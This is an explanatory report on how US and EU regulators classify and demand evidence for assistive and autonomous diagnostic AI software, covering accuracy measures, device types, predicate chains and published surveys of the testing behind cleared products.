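# Evidence standards for assistive and autonomous AI in medical diagnosis

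## How diagnostic software reaches the market and how its accuracy is measured

Diagnostic software analyses medical images or other patient data for signs of disease. An assistive device gives clinicians information to consider as they interpret the data themselves, such as a mark or score for a suspicious spot on a mammogram. An autonomous device issues the result itself. For example, it may report whether photographs of a patient's retina show diabetic eye disease, without a clinician interpreting the photographs. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates both kinds of device and asks their makers for different evidence.

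The FDA has reviewed such products for three decades. In 1995 it approved a semi-automated reader of cervical smear slides, partly built on neural networks, according to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a review by scientists at the agency. The law that governs these products is older, and Congress wrote it for medical devices in general rather than for software specifically.

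### Intended use and device class

A device's legal treatment starts with its intended use, the purpose for which its maker offers it. *Meaning of intended uses*, in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), defines intended use by the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. Labels, advertisements, sales talk and the product's design can all be evidence of that intent. A maker's knowledge that clinicians use its authorised device in some other way does not by itself give the device a new intended use. For example, if a maker sells a program as an aid to radiologists and then learns that some of them simply accept whatever it reports, that knowledge alone does not make the program an autonomous device.

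The indications for use are narrower than the intended use and name the disease and the patients. The FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* gives the example of a scalpel, whose intended use is to cut tissue and whose label might add that it is for incisions in the cornea. A device's class depends on its intended use, its indications for use, and the risk it poses to the patient or user. The agency has classified about 1,700 generic types of device in this way.

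The FDA's *Regulatory Controls* sets out the requirements for each of the three classes of device. General controls apply to all three unless a regulation exempts a device. They include registration, good manufacturing practice, reports of adverse events and the FDA's power to order a recall. Class I devices carry the lowest risk and need only these controls. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which the FDA sets for a specific type of device and which can include particular tests, labelling or surveillance after sale. Class III devices sustain life, are very important in preventing harm to health, or may pose an unreasonable risk, and they need premarket approval. According to Petrick and colleagues, most software that processes medical images is in class II, whether or not it uses AI.

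Special controls can be very specific. The FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved software that marks possible breast cancers, lung nodules and dental caries from class III to class II. Under the special controls, a maker must present test results showing that the device "improves reader performance", a reader being the clinician who interprets the image. The labelling must describe the patients, the users and their training, and the situations in which the software may fail. The order that sets these evidence requirements also defines the device type as one that does not replace review by a qualified radiologist.

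### Three routes to market

Any device of a type not on sale before 28 May 1976 starts in class III, however harmless it is. Its maker must obtain premarket approval unless the device qualifies for one of two other routes.

The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* describes premarket approval as the "most stringent" application the agency requires. The maker must supply enough valid scientific evidence to assure the FDA that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, and the application includes a section on clinical investigations.

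The De Novo route is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. The maker asks the FDA to place the device in class I or II and must show that general controls, alone or with special controls, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The maker must also show that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* explains that a grant creates a regulation for the whole device type, with special controls if the type is in class II, and that later makers can compare their own devices with the first.

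The 510(k) route, named after a section of the statute, relies on that comparison. The applicant picks a device already legally on sale, the predicate, and argues that its own is "substantially equivalent". This means that the new device has the same intended use and that any technical differences neither raise different questions of safety or effectiveness nor make it worse. The standard of proof is therefore relative to the predicate, whereas the other two routes require a case for the device in its own right. The FDA usually decides within 90 days, according to its *Premarket Notification 510(k)*. The FDA approves a premarket approval application, grants a De Novo request and clears a 510(k), though press reports often miss these distinctions.

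Nearly all AI devices take the third route. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts 1,614 entries in the September 2026 version of the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices. Of these, 1,553 came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Radiology accounts for 1,230, or 76%, and cardiovascular medicine is second with 154. Growth has been steep, with 42 of the listed decisions dating from the two decades to 2015 and 335 from 2025 alone, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

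The total is approximate. The FDA finds entries by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and warns that the list is not comprehensive. The list also covers all kinds of AI, including software that only helps a technician acquire a better image, so the number of radiology products that detect or diagnose disease must be smaller than 1,230. In April 2026 the agency refused to exempt a group of radiology AI devices from 510(k) review, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

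### The European counterpart

The European Union relies on notified bodies, organisations that national authorities designate to check medical devices, and has no equivalent of the FDA's review. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation, the maker of any device above the lowest risk class must have a notified body check that it complies with the law. If the device passes, the maker may put the CE mark on it and sell it throughout the Union. There were 51 notified bodies in October 2025, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

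*Regulation (EU) 2017/745* sorts devices into four classes, from I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III. Rule 11, which the legal site Lexaris reprints, sets the class for software. Software that supplies information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa, unless such a decision could lead to serious deterioration or surgery (class IIb) or to death or irreversible deterioration (class III). The class therefore depends on the harm a wrong decision could cause, and the rule does not distinguish software that advises a clinician from software that works alone. The regulation's definition of a device that allows "direct diagnosis" likewise includes devices that give the diagnosis by themselves and devices that give decisive information for one.

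The law firm Gleiss Lutz observes that Rule 11 leaves virtually no medical software in class I, and makers have complained about the rule. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify the regulation, which would move some software to a lower class. Amand-Eeckhout's *Medical devices* (2026) still listed the proposal as legislation in progress in March 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), the main attraction for makers is that a device moved to the lowest class would no longer need a notified body.

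### Counting right and wrong answers

Whatever route the software takes to market, somebody has to measure how often it is right. The simplest way is to run it on patients whose diagnosis is already known and count the results, which gives its standalone performance. Suppose the software is run on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
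| Software positive | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Software negative | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the software flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag, here 720 of 900, or 80%. Both are calculated from patients whose true condition is known. A patient who has only the software's result needs the predictive values, which give the chance that the result is correct. The positive predictive value is the chance that a patient with a positive result is sick, here 90 of 270, or 33%, so two of every three positive results are false even though the software flags 90% of sick patients. The negative predictive value is the chance that a patient with a negative result is healthy, here 720 of 730, or 98.6%.

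The predictive values depend heavily on prevalence, the share of the tested population that has the disease, which is 10% in the table. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

With the same sensitivity and specificity, the software's positive predictive value falls from 82% in a test set where half the patients are sick to about 4% in a screening programme where 1% of people are. Among 1,000 people screened, it flags 9 of the 10 who have the disease and 198 of the 990 who do not.

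Sensitivity and specificity do not change with prevalence in this way, so developers often enrich the test set with diseased cases, making them a larger share than in practice. Without enrichment, a study of a disease that affects one person in a hundred would need about 10,000 patients to find 100 sick ones. Even with 100, an observed sensitivity of 90% would be compatible with a true figure of anywhere from roughly 83% to 94%. Petrick and colleagues accept enrichment on the condition that it changes only the proportion of sick patients. If the added cases are also easier to detect than usual, for instance because the tumours are large, the measured sensitivity will be too high, and correcting for prevalence will not fix it.

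The way a developer divides its data can also inflate measured accuracy. Petrick and colleagues want software to be tested on patients whose images were not used to train it, preferably patients from different hospitals. Two images of the same patient are not independent evidence. Even when a single hospital's patients are split at random, the two groups resemble each other more than either resembles patients at another hospital.

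Most diagnostic software computes a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the score counts as positive. If a lower threshold in the example caught 97 of the 100 sick patients but flagged 360 healthy ones, sensitivity would rise to 97% and specificity would drop to 60%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off, with sensitivity on the vertical axis, the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) on the horizontal axis, and one point for each possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation of sick from healthy, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Researchers can draw the same curve for clinicians by asking them to rate how likely disease is in each case, which makes the AUC convenient for comparing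 clinicians with and without software.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is less informative about a device that issues a result, because such a device runs at one threshold and its patients are affected only by the sensitivity and specificity at that threshold. Two products with the same AUC may miss quite different numbers of patients who have the disease.

### How anyone knows the right answer

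Every figure so far depends on the columns of the table being correct. They are filled in using a reference standard, which is a method for deciding what each patient truly had. It may be a biopsy, the later course of the illness, a more accurate scan or the joint opinion of several experts. Any of these can be wrong, as when a biopsy needle misses the tumour. Doctors also seldom biopsy patients who look healthy, so disease in that group can go uncounted. Experts who study the same blurred image as the software may all overlook the same thing.

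Small error rates in the reference standard can greatly distort measured accuracy. If software is never wrong, but an expert panel finds all 100 sick patients and mislabels 45 of the 900 healthy ones as sick, the study would record those 45 correct negatives as misses and measure the software's sensitivity as 69% (100 of 145). Errors in the reference standard can also make software look more accurate than it is. Software that has learned from experts' labels may share the experts' mistakes, and a panel of similar experts will then mark it right when both are wrong. Petrick and colleagues list the lack of a clear reference standard for tools that take measurements from images among the FDA's open scientific problems.

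Even well-measured accuracy does not show that a device benefits patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and the medical literature for every AI device that the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. The search could have missed unregistered studies, and nobody would expect a mortality trial of software that only sharpens images. But these two allowances cannot account for such a large gap, so the case for most of these devices rests on accuracy figures of the kind described here.

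According to Petrick and colleagues, when a clinician has to interpret a device's output, the FDA generally requires a test of clinicians using the device, in addition to any test of the software alone. In the table, the software missed 10 sick patients and raised 180 false alarms. If the software is autonomous, those errors reach patients uncorrected. If it is assistive, a clinician may find some of the 10 and dismiss many of the 180, or may trust the software and correct none of them. The question is what evidence a maker should have to provide with and without clinician review, and whether that review is good enough to justify the difference.

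## What regulators mean by assistive and autonomous

The FDA regulations for the main types of diagnostic imaging software do not use the words "assistive" or "autonomous". Each regulation begins with an identification, a paragraph that describes the type of device and often sets limits on it, and then lists the special controls. A sentence or two in the identification determines whether a clinician has to look at the image, and the evidence a maker must supply differs accordingly.

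### Four types of radiology software

Four of the regulations cover radiology. Computer-assisted detection (CADe) software marks places in an image that may be abnormal. The FDA regulates it as a medical image analyzer, under a regulation that dates from the agency's 2020 reclassification. Under the current wording in the eCFR, such a device is "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist", and the maker may not offer it for triage or for recommending a diagnosis. For example, the software may mark a spot on a lung X-ray but not report how likely the spot is to be cancer.

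Computer-assisted diagnosis (CADx) software characterises lesions that may be cancer. The clinician picks out the lesion and the software scores it. The FDA's regulation for this type of software leaves decisions about diagnosis and treatment to "the clinical user". The agency created the type in 2017 for a product called QuantX, according to its order in the Federal Register (2020).

Software that both finds and characterises abnormalities falls under a combined type, CADe/x, which covers fractures and other findings as well as cancer. The FDA created this type in May 2018 for OsteoDetect, a program that looks for wrist fractures, but added it to the published regulations only in June 2025, through *Classification of the Radiological Computer-Assisted Detection and Diagnosis Software* (2025). The regulation bars using the software to replace "a complete clinician's review" and requires labelling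 that explains how to interpret the output. The clinicians in the maker's tests must resemble the intended users in training, certification and years of experience.

Computer-assisted triage (CADt) software alerts clinicians that an urgent scan is waiting. The category began in February 2018 with ContaCT, a stroke-alert product from Viz.ai. The regulation bars the software from pointing to a location in the image or removing a case from the reading queue, and requires it to work "in parallel with the standard of care". If the software misses an urgent scan, a radiologist still reads that scan in its usual turn.

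The boundaries between these types depend on what the software shows the clinician. When a commenter asked the FDA to classify three examples during the rulemaking on CADe, the agency said software marking an image would be CADe, software giving numerical measures of disease risk would probably be CADx, and software suggesting a reading order would probably be CADt. One algorithm that recognises lung nodules could therefore be any of these types, depending on whether its maker chooses to display a mark, a score or an alert.

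The evidence required depends on the type of software. Makers of CADe, CADx and CADe/x software must show that it improves reader performance. Makers of CADt software must report its standalone performance and show that it triages effectively, for example by shortening the wait before a clinician opens an urgent scan, but they need not show that anyone reads the scan more accurately. When the FDA refused the 510(k) exemption for radiology AI in April 2026, it declined to treat even CADe, CADx and CADe/x as interchangeable. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency reasoned that testing whether software can find lesions requires different methods from testing its score for a lesion the user has already found.

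Companies use the terms more loosely. Vara, a Berlin maker of mammography software, applies "CADx" to products that both mark a finding and grade its suspicion, which US regulations would class as CADe/x. Most of the computer-aided devices that the FDA has authorised support a clinician's decision and are not primary diagnostic tools, according to *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US radiology regulation.

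### Retinal software

The regulation for retinal diagnostic software is in the part of the code on eye devices. The FDA wrote it after a request, recorded in *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*, for software that screens people for diabetic eye disease. The definition in the eCFR covers prescription software that evaluates images of the eye "for diagnostic screening to identify retinal diseases or conditions". People call these devices autonomous because the definition does not reserve the reading or the decision for a clinician, though it does not forbid a clinician from looking as well.

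The special controls suit a device whose result is used on its own. The maker must report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values for each result the software can give, and must measure how much the output varies with the operator and the camera. The maker must also train users to take good photographs and show that the training works. Unlike users of radiology software, who must be able to interpret an image, users of the retinal device mainly need to be able to take one. The label must warn that the device gives "a screening diagnosis only" and that patients should be advised to get follow-up care.

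Health care providers may use AEYE-DS, a later retinal product, to check automatically for diabetic retinopathy that has passed the mild stage, according to a database of FDA clearances kept by the consultancy Innolitics. The indication does not require these providers to be eye specialists.

### Four questions in one word

People who call a device autonomous may be referring to any of four things: whether a clinician sees the same images, who issues the result, who can stop an error before it reaches the patient, and who is liable for the harm if nobody stops it. The table shows what the regulations provide for on each point, which may differ from what happens in a clinic.

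| Type | Clinician sees the same images? | Who issues the result? | Who can stop an error first? | Who is liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADe | Yes | Clinician | Clinician, by dismissing a false mark or finding an unmarked lesion | Not addressed |
| CADx | Yes | Clinician | Clinician, by discounting the score | Not addressed |
| CADe/x | Yes | Clinician | Clinician, by overruling the finding | Not addressed |
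| CADt | Yes, with or without an alert | Software issues the alert, clinician the diagnosis | Clinician, though the error may already have delayed a reading | Not addressed |
| Retinal software | Not required | Software | Nobody has to check; a specialist may correct a false positive at follow-up | Not addressed |

A clinician who sees the images cannot always stop an error, and the FDA has made this argument itself. Harrison.ai, the developer that had petitioned for the exemption, claimed that radiologists readily detect harmful changes in a device by looking at the images or through routine testing. Carey reports that the agency disagreed. For an individual patient, nobody may know whether the software or the reader is right until after a misdiagnosis. In breast screening, a doctor often needs a biopsy to tell a true positive from a false one.

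The agency's own definitions of CADe, CADx and CADe/x nevertheless rely on a clinician to weigh the output. The two positions are consistent if clinicians catch some errors and miss others, but the definitions give no way to tell how much human review helps.

Some safeguards work without anyone reading the individual image. Vara has a European certification for software that reports some mammograms as normal with no radiologist reading them. Its monitoring system sends all of a site's mammograms back to radiologists if performance signals go outside set limits. This can protect later patients but does not help a woman whose cancer the software has already missed. Vara calls the function Autonomous Triage, although the US triage regulation does not allow software to remove cases from the reading queue.

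None of the five regulations addresses liability. FDA classification sets the terms on which a maker may sell a device. If a patient is harmed, a court decides who pays, mostly under state law on malpractice and defective products. The CADx regulation makes the clinician the decision-maker, which a maker may be able to cite in court, but it does not make the clinician liable, and the retinal regulation's silence does not make the maker liable.

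### The American Medical Association's classes

American doctors and insurers use different terms for the same software. The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes doctors use to report their services for payment. *CPT Appendix S* sorts software into three classes by its output and the role of that output in care. The panel in charge of the codes revised the definitions in May 2026.

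Assistive software supplies clinically relevant data without deriving a number or category from them or drawing a conclusion. A physician or other qualified professional must interpret the data and write the report. Augmentative software derives something new, such as a risk score or disease category, but also draws no independent conclusion. Autonomous software derives such values and interprets them without a physician's involvement at the time. The previous edition, the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* (2025), gives an example of each: assessing heart-failure-type risk from an electrocardiogram is assistive, estimating coronary blood flow is augmentative, and automated retinal imaging is autonomous.

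The autonomous class has its own scale of three levels:

- **Level I:** the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician must decide whether to accept it.
- **Level II:** the software recommends a course of management that will go ahead, after a reasonable opportunity for someone to cancel it.
- **Level III:** the software starts managing the patient and continues unless a physician steps in.

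The scale measures how hard it is for a physician to stop the software. The level does not depend on whether the physician has seen the underlying images. In August 2026, the FDA suggested its own scale in a discussion paper on generative AI, ranging from information that directs no action to fully autonomous action. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) summarises the FDA's paper.

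The AMA's classes do not always match the FDA's types. CADx software might describe a lesion as "suggestive of" cancer, wording the AMA allows for assistive software. If it gave the lesion a score instead, it would be augmentative. The FDA regulates both versions under the same rule and requires the same proof that the software improves reading. Triage software does not clearly fit any of the AMA's classes. An alert contains no diagnosis, so "assistive" seems closest, but it changes the order in which patients get attention before any clinician has approved the change.

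The FDA and the AMA differ most over Level I. An FDA database entry for fracture software under the CADe/x regulation describes its output as "a concurrent read for presence or absence of fracture", with the clinician making the primary decisions. The FDA considers this an aid, but the AMA's wording could make the same product autonomous at Level I if "fracture present" counts as a definitive diagnosis, because the software reaches that conclusion by itself and a physician then accepts or rejects it. Richard Frank, a member of the CPT panel, has told the AMA that autonomous devices will remain "under the judgment of the prudent physician", so a device can be autonomous in this sense even if a doctor reviews its output.

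The difference comes partly from purpose, because the AMA's classes help applicants word a billing code and do not determine whether a product may be sold. The classes do come with some evidence requirements. A new kind of augmentative score should have a demonstrated effect on how doctors manage patients, which is more than the CADx regulation requires. But the panel has accepted only 43 codes under the scheme, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, and most codes for AI services are temporary ones that let doctors collect data on a new technology.

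### Cases that strain the definitions

A family doctor's clinic photographs the retinas of a patient with diabetes, and the software reports no disease beyond a mild stage. The doctor may have the photographs on screen but, without an eye specialist's training, cannot tell whether the result is right. The doctor can still consider whether the patient has symptoms or is unlikely to attend a referral. The FDA's regulation and the AMA's example both classify this software as autonomous, probably at Level I because the doctor still has to act on the result.

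A false positive sends the patient to an eye specialist, who examines the eye and corrects the mistake, but after a false negative the patient goes home and nobody looks again until the next screening or until sight begins to fail. Having a doctor in the room does little about false negatives, the more dangerous error, so it seems right to classify the device by who reads the image.

Software that assesses skin lesions is harder to classify. Suppose that a program scores moles for family doctors, and its maker describes the score as one factor to consider among others. The device is formally assistive, because the doctor can see the mole, decides on the referral and can overrule the score. But a doctor who is less accurate than the software at assessing moles has little reason to overrule it, and may simply follow the score in practice.

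The radiology regulations do not cover photographs of skin, but they show two ways of dealing with users who are not the usual specialists. One is to read the rule flexibly. The CADe regulation refers to a "qualified radiologist", but in 2023 the FDA cleared a dental product from Overjet under it. The product's intended use, as listed by Innolitics (2023), refers to "a complete dentist's review" instead. Dentists read their patients' X-rays every day, so the substitution seems to matter little. A family doctor's review of a mole would be a weaker substitute for a dermatologist's.

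The other way is to test the product on the people who will use it, as the CADe/x regulation requires. This would show whether family doctors do better with the software than without it, but not why. If the software were more accurate than the doctors and they simply adopted its answers, their measured performance would rise, and the maker would have met the standard for an assistive device even though the doctors added nothing. In its discussion paper, the FDA recognises that limited expertise makes errors harder to spot, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), but it makes the point about software for patients.

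A radiologist who has the expertise to question a CADe/x product's results may still sign whatever it reports. Soon after the FDA created this device type, the biomedical engineer Hyman (2018) noted in *FDA Defines Radiological Computer Assisted Detection and Diagnosis Software* that the FDA's order did not settle how users should treat the results, which could range from "immediately believe and act on" to "deeply question every time". He added that a user cannot retrace how software trained on a very large dataset reached its answer, and doubted whether advice to use one's professional judgement has any practical meaning in that situation.

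The FDA's orders address this behaviour mainly through labelling. The Federal Register order on CADx lists four risks, including wrong results and use on the wrong patients, but it doesn't list clinicians accepting the output without looking. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) lists the risk that clinicians will use an alert as a diagnosis, and offers testing and labelling as the remedy. When a commenter on the CADe order proposed periodic retraining for clinicians, the FDA declined. It considered labelling that describes the intended users and their training an effective way to address misuse by physicians.

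The product this radiologist signs for is still assistive, because its legal treatment depends on its intended use. But for the patient, the software effectively issued the result, and nobody was in a position to stop an error. The maker had to report the software's standalone accuracy, but won clearance on evidence about clinicians who were supposed to weigh its output. Likewise, a retinal screening device does not become assistive because an eye specialist rereads every photograph. The legal treatment depends on the maker's conduct. If its sales staff pitched the radiology product as a way to skip the reading, the FDA could treat it as a different device.

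## Predicate devices and substantial equivalence

A company that wants to sell assistive software in the United States usually has to compare it with an older product, called a predicate. The choice of predicate determines which special controls the new device must meet and affects how much new testing the company must do.

### The decision step by step

FDA reviewers follow a flowchart. The agency's guide to the decisions in it is *The 510(k) Program* (2014), and the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) reproduces the chart in its *510(k) Decision Making Flowchart*.

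A maker needs a new 510(k) whenever a change to its device could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. One example is Accipio Ix, a triage product from MaxQ AI that flags brain scans that may show bleeding. The FDA first cleared it in October 2018. According to Yuba and Iwasaki (2022), in *Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices*, MaxQ later replaced the original algorithm with a convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to images, and had to apply again.

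After confirming that the predicate is legally on sale, the reviewer checks whether the two devices have the same intended use. The two versions of Accipio Ix did, since both flagged the same kind of scan for the same users. If the indications for use differ somewhat, the FDA's *Premarket Notification Procedures* (2015) requires the maker to explain why the difference is not critical to the device's diagnostic use and does not affect safety or effectiveness. If the intended use itself is new, the device is not substantially equivalent and falls into class III.

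The regulations for assistive radiology software all leave the reading to a clinician, so autonomous software meant to replace the radiologist would have a different intended use from any predicate of those types. Its maker would need a De Novo grant or premarket approval. A company that keeps a clinician in the intended use can stay on the 510(k) route, even if its software would perform as well without one.

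The reviewer then compares the technology. If it is the same, the chart leads directly to a finding of equivalence. If it differs, as it did for Accipio Ix, the reviewer asks whether the differences raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. A neural network might miss more bleeds than the algorithm it replaced, but reviewers already had to check for missed bleeds with the older algorithm. Software that keeps learning after it is sold might fail this test, because the reviewer would have to ask whether next year's version would still be accurate, a question that does not arise with a fixed predicate.

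Finally, the reviewer checks that acceptable methods exist for measuring the effect of the differences, and then whether the results demonstrate equivalence. MaxQ tested the new version on 360 scans and reported a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 93%, compared with 92% and 86% for the old one. A new device does not have to match its predicate on every measure. Under the FDA's guidance *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications* (2018), the agency may compare the probable benefits and risks of the two devices when their technology differs. Software that misses fewer bleeds but raises some extra false alarms could therefore still pass.

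With AI, nearly everything depends on these final steps. Two networks of identical design can behave quite differently if they learned from different images, so comparing designs reveals little. Kim (2026), a law article, calls substantial equivalence "fundamentally incompatible" with machine learning and objects that the FDA judges neural networks by a process designed for catheters and leg braces. The objection is persuasive about comparing designs but weaker against a decision based on measured performance, provided that the tests are good and the predicate is a sensible comparison.

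### What a clearance asserts

A positive decision places the new device in the same class as its predicate and under the same requirements. When the decision relies on performance data, the FDA requires the maker to conclude in its public summary that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate and performs at least as well.

Clearance is not official approval, and a maker who creates that impression is guilty of misbranding under the rule reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification*. Clearance also does not mean that the device has reached a fixed level of accuracy or that patients do better when doctors use it. Nor does it mean that two cleared products agree with each other. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a 2026 review of software that analyses coronary plaque, makes this point about products that doctors might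 assume are interchangeable.

A class II device cleared through the 510(k) route must meet the special controls for its type as well as show substantial equivalence to a predicate. These controls can set requirements that do not depend on the predicate, so a weak predicate need not lead to weak successors. Critics of the 510(k) route often leave this out. For software that reads images, the special controls matter more than the comparison with the predicate.

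### Mammography software moves to the 510(k) route

The FDA regulated CADe software for mammograms as class III for nearly 20 years, so each new product needed premarket approval. The agency proposed a change in June 2018 and published its final order on 22 January 2020. From 21 February, makers of the CADe software covered by the order could use the 510(k) route. The FDA concluded that it knew enough about these products to write adequate special controls. One of the two commenters on the proposal had requested postmarket data, but the special controls do not include it.

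The order also removed an anomaly in which software that only marked breast lesions needed premarket approval, while software that both marked and scored them could take the 510(k) route. This had been the case for more than a year, since the FDA cleared Transpara, a mammography product from ScreenPoint Medical, as CADe/x software in November 2018.

The central special control requires the maker to prove that the device improves reader performance in the intended patients when clinicians use it as instructed. The maker must fix the test methods in advance and use suitable measures of accuracy, such as sensitivity, specificity or an ROC curve. The test set must include enough cases from each important subgroup to estimate performance in that subgroup, with confidence intervals. The label must summarize the tests in detail and break down the results by factors such as lesion type, disease stage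 and imaging equipment.

The order sets no minimum improvement and does not always require a reader study. It also allows standalone tests or side-by-side comparisons where those suit the device. A maker might therefore argue that its software will help readers because it performs as well as a predicate already shown to help them.

The FDA has accepted modest improvements. Yuba and Iwasaki list seven retrospective reader studies behind authorised products, five for breast cancer and two for fractures. Most of these products are CADe/x, which has the same requirement to improve reading. In each study, 14 to 24 readers read 175 to 390 cases. The software raised their AUC by 0.02 to 0.06. Transpara had the smallest gain, from 0.86 to 0.88.

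### How predicates form chains

A De Novo device is the first predicate for its type. The FDA judges later devices of that type against its safety and effectiveness information, as Petrick and colleagues explain. Once cleared, those later devices can also serve as predicates. Innolitics' *April 2026* (2026) describes how 3Shape recently won clearance for software that looks for caries and tooth wear in scans of the mouth, with Dental Monitoring's De Novo device as the predicate. Makers of retinal software can likewise use IDx-DR as a predicate.

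*Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) traced the predicate chains of 98 computer-aided radiology devices that the FDA had cleared by October 2023, using the predicate number in each device's public summary. All 67 triage devices descended from ContaCT. The six CADe devices descended from RapidScreen RS-2000, which had premarket approval. Makers can use it as a predicate now that the FDA has moved its device type to class II. The other 25 devices, which were CADx or CADe/x, descended from QuantX or OsteoDetect.

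Some devices have predicates built for a different diagnostic task. Transpara, which detects breast cancer, used the wrist fracture detector OsteoDetect as its predicate, then became the most common predicate for later breast software. A product that detects collapsed lungs used the fracture detector BoneView, and EchoGo Pro, which detects coronary artery disease on heart ultrasound, used a product for breast ultrasound. Youssef and colleagues conclude that such devices may meet the FDA's definition of equivalence even though their diagnostic functions are far from equivalent. The individual links reported in the paper are more reliable than its totals, which vary from passage to passage.

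ScreenPoint's predicate was a wrist-fracture program, which determined the rules its software had to meet. The company's evidence that the software finds breast cancer came from its own reader study, with 14 readers and 240 mammography cases. The comparison with the predicate means very little, because nobody can say whether software is "as effective" at finding tumours as another program is at finding fractures. Any assurance has to come from the special controls.

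### Whether small differences add up

Even when a new device does the same job as its predicate, performance can decline over a chain of successors. If reviewers accept a device as equivalent when its sensitivity is no more than two percentage points below its predicate's, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80% over five successors without any single drop looking alarming. Metal-on-metal hip implants are a precedent outside software. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, a failure to appreciate the differences between versions of these implants had disastrous effects on patients.

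CADe, CADx and CADe/x software has some protection against this, because each product must improve readers' performance over unaided reading, whatever its predicate achieved. Triage software has no such requirement, so a decline is most likely there. Figures collected by Yuba and Iwasaki allow a rough check for software that detects blockages in large brain arteries, a cause of severe stroke.

| Device | FDA decision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
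|---|---|---|---|
| ContaCT | February 2018 | 87.8% | 89.6% |
| BriefCase | December 2019 | 88.8% | 87.2% |
| CINA | June 2020 | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| Rapid LVO | July 2020 | 97.0% | 95.6% |
| HALO | November 2020 | 91.1% | 87.0% |

All four successors reported higher sensitivity than ContaCT, and two reported slightly lower specificity. The table shows no sign of a steady decline in performance, but it cannot rule one out, because the makers used different test sets and an easier set of scans could produce the same pattern.

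Later versions of a product can also have less evidence from reader studies. ScreenPoint ran a second reader study when it extended Transpara to tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces many image slices. The FDA accepted standalone tests when the company added images from Fujifilm's machines in 2019 and again in 2021. Petrick and colleagues note that standalone results provide a benchmark that can reduce the need for clinical testing in later submissions. Less clinical testing is reasonable if the software's marks and scores are much the same as before, since readers then have little reason to respond differently. It becomes less reasonable as updates accumulate and the version on sale differs more from the one that readers tested.

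In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) mapped the predicates of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate that did not use AI. In radiology, the software's task often changed from one device to the next in the chain of predicates. The researchers considered this a safety concern, although they found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself.

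The pattern was similar in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined the 159 devices on the FDA's AI list that the agency cleared through 510(k) that year. It identified 141 different predicates, 91 of which used AI. The other 50 may include some AI products, because the paper relied on the FDA's incomplete list to tell them apart. The predicates had been on the market for a median of 2.2 years, and 137 of the 141 had themselves been cleared through 510(k), by comparison with other devices.

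Speed gives makers a reason to prefer the 510(k) route. In 2024, the median time from submission to decision was 151 days for a 510(k) and 372 days for a De Novo request.

### What surveys of the evidence have found

Yuba and Iwasaki compared the testing of 45 AI devices for triage, detection or diagnosis in the United States with that of 12 in Japan. Of the 45 US devices, 35 were authorized on the basis of standalone testing: 31 triage products and four updates to existing products. Yuba and Iwasaki classed the other ten under reader testing, though two of them were retinal devices that issue their own result. Only three of the 45, including both retinal devices, had prospective studies, which recruit patients and then test the device on them.

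Japan's regulator, by contrast, accepted standalone tests for nine of the 12 devices and had no prospective study for any of them. The difference is clearest for software that detects polyps during a colonoscopy. The American product, GI Genius, had a randomised trial of 685 patients, in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a potentially precancerous growth, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. Japan's regulator approved EndoBRAIN-EYE after a test on 12 hours of recorded video containing 300 lesions. Both products assist a doctor who is looking at the same screen, but only the American trial measured whether doctors found more polyps with the software. The Japanese test measured how well the software detected them on its own.

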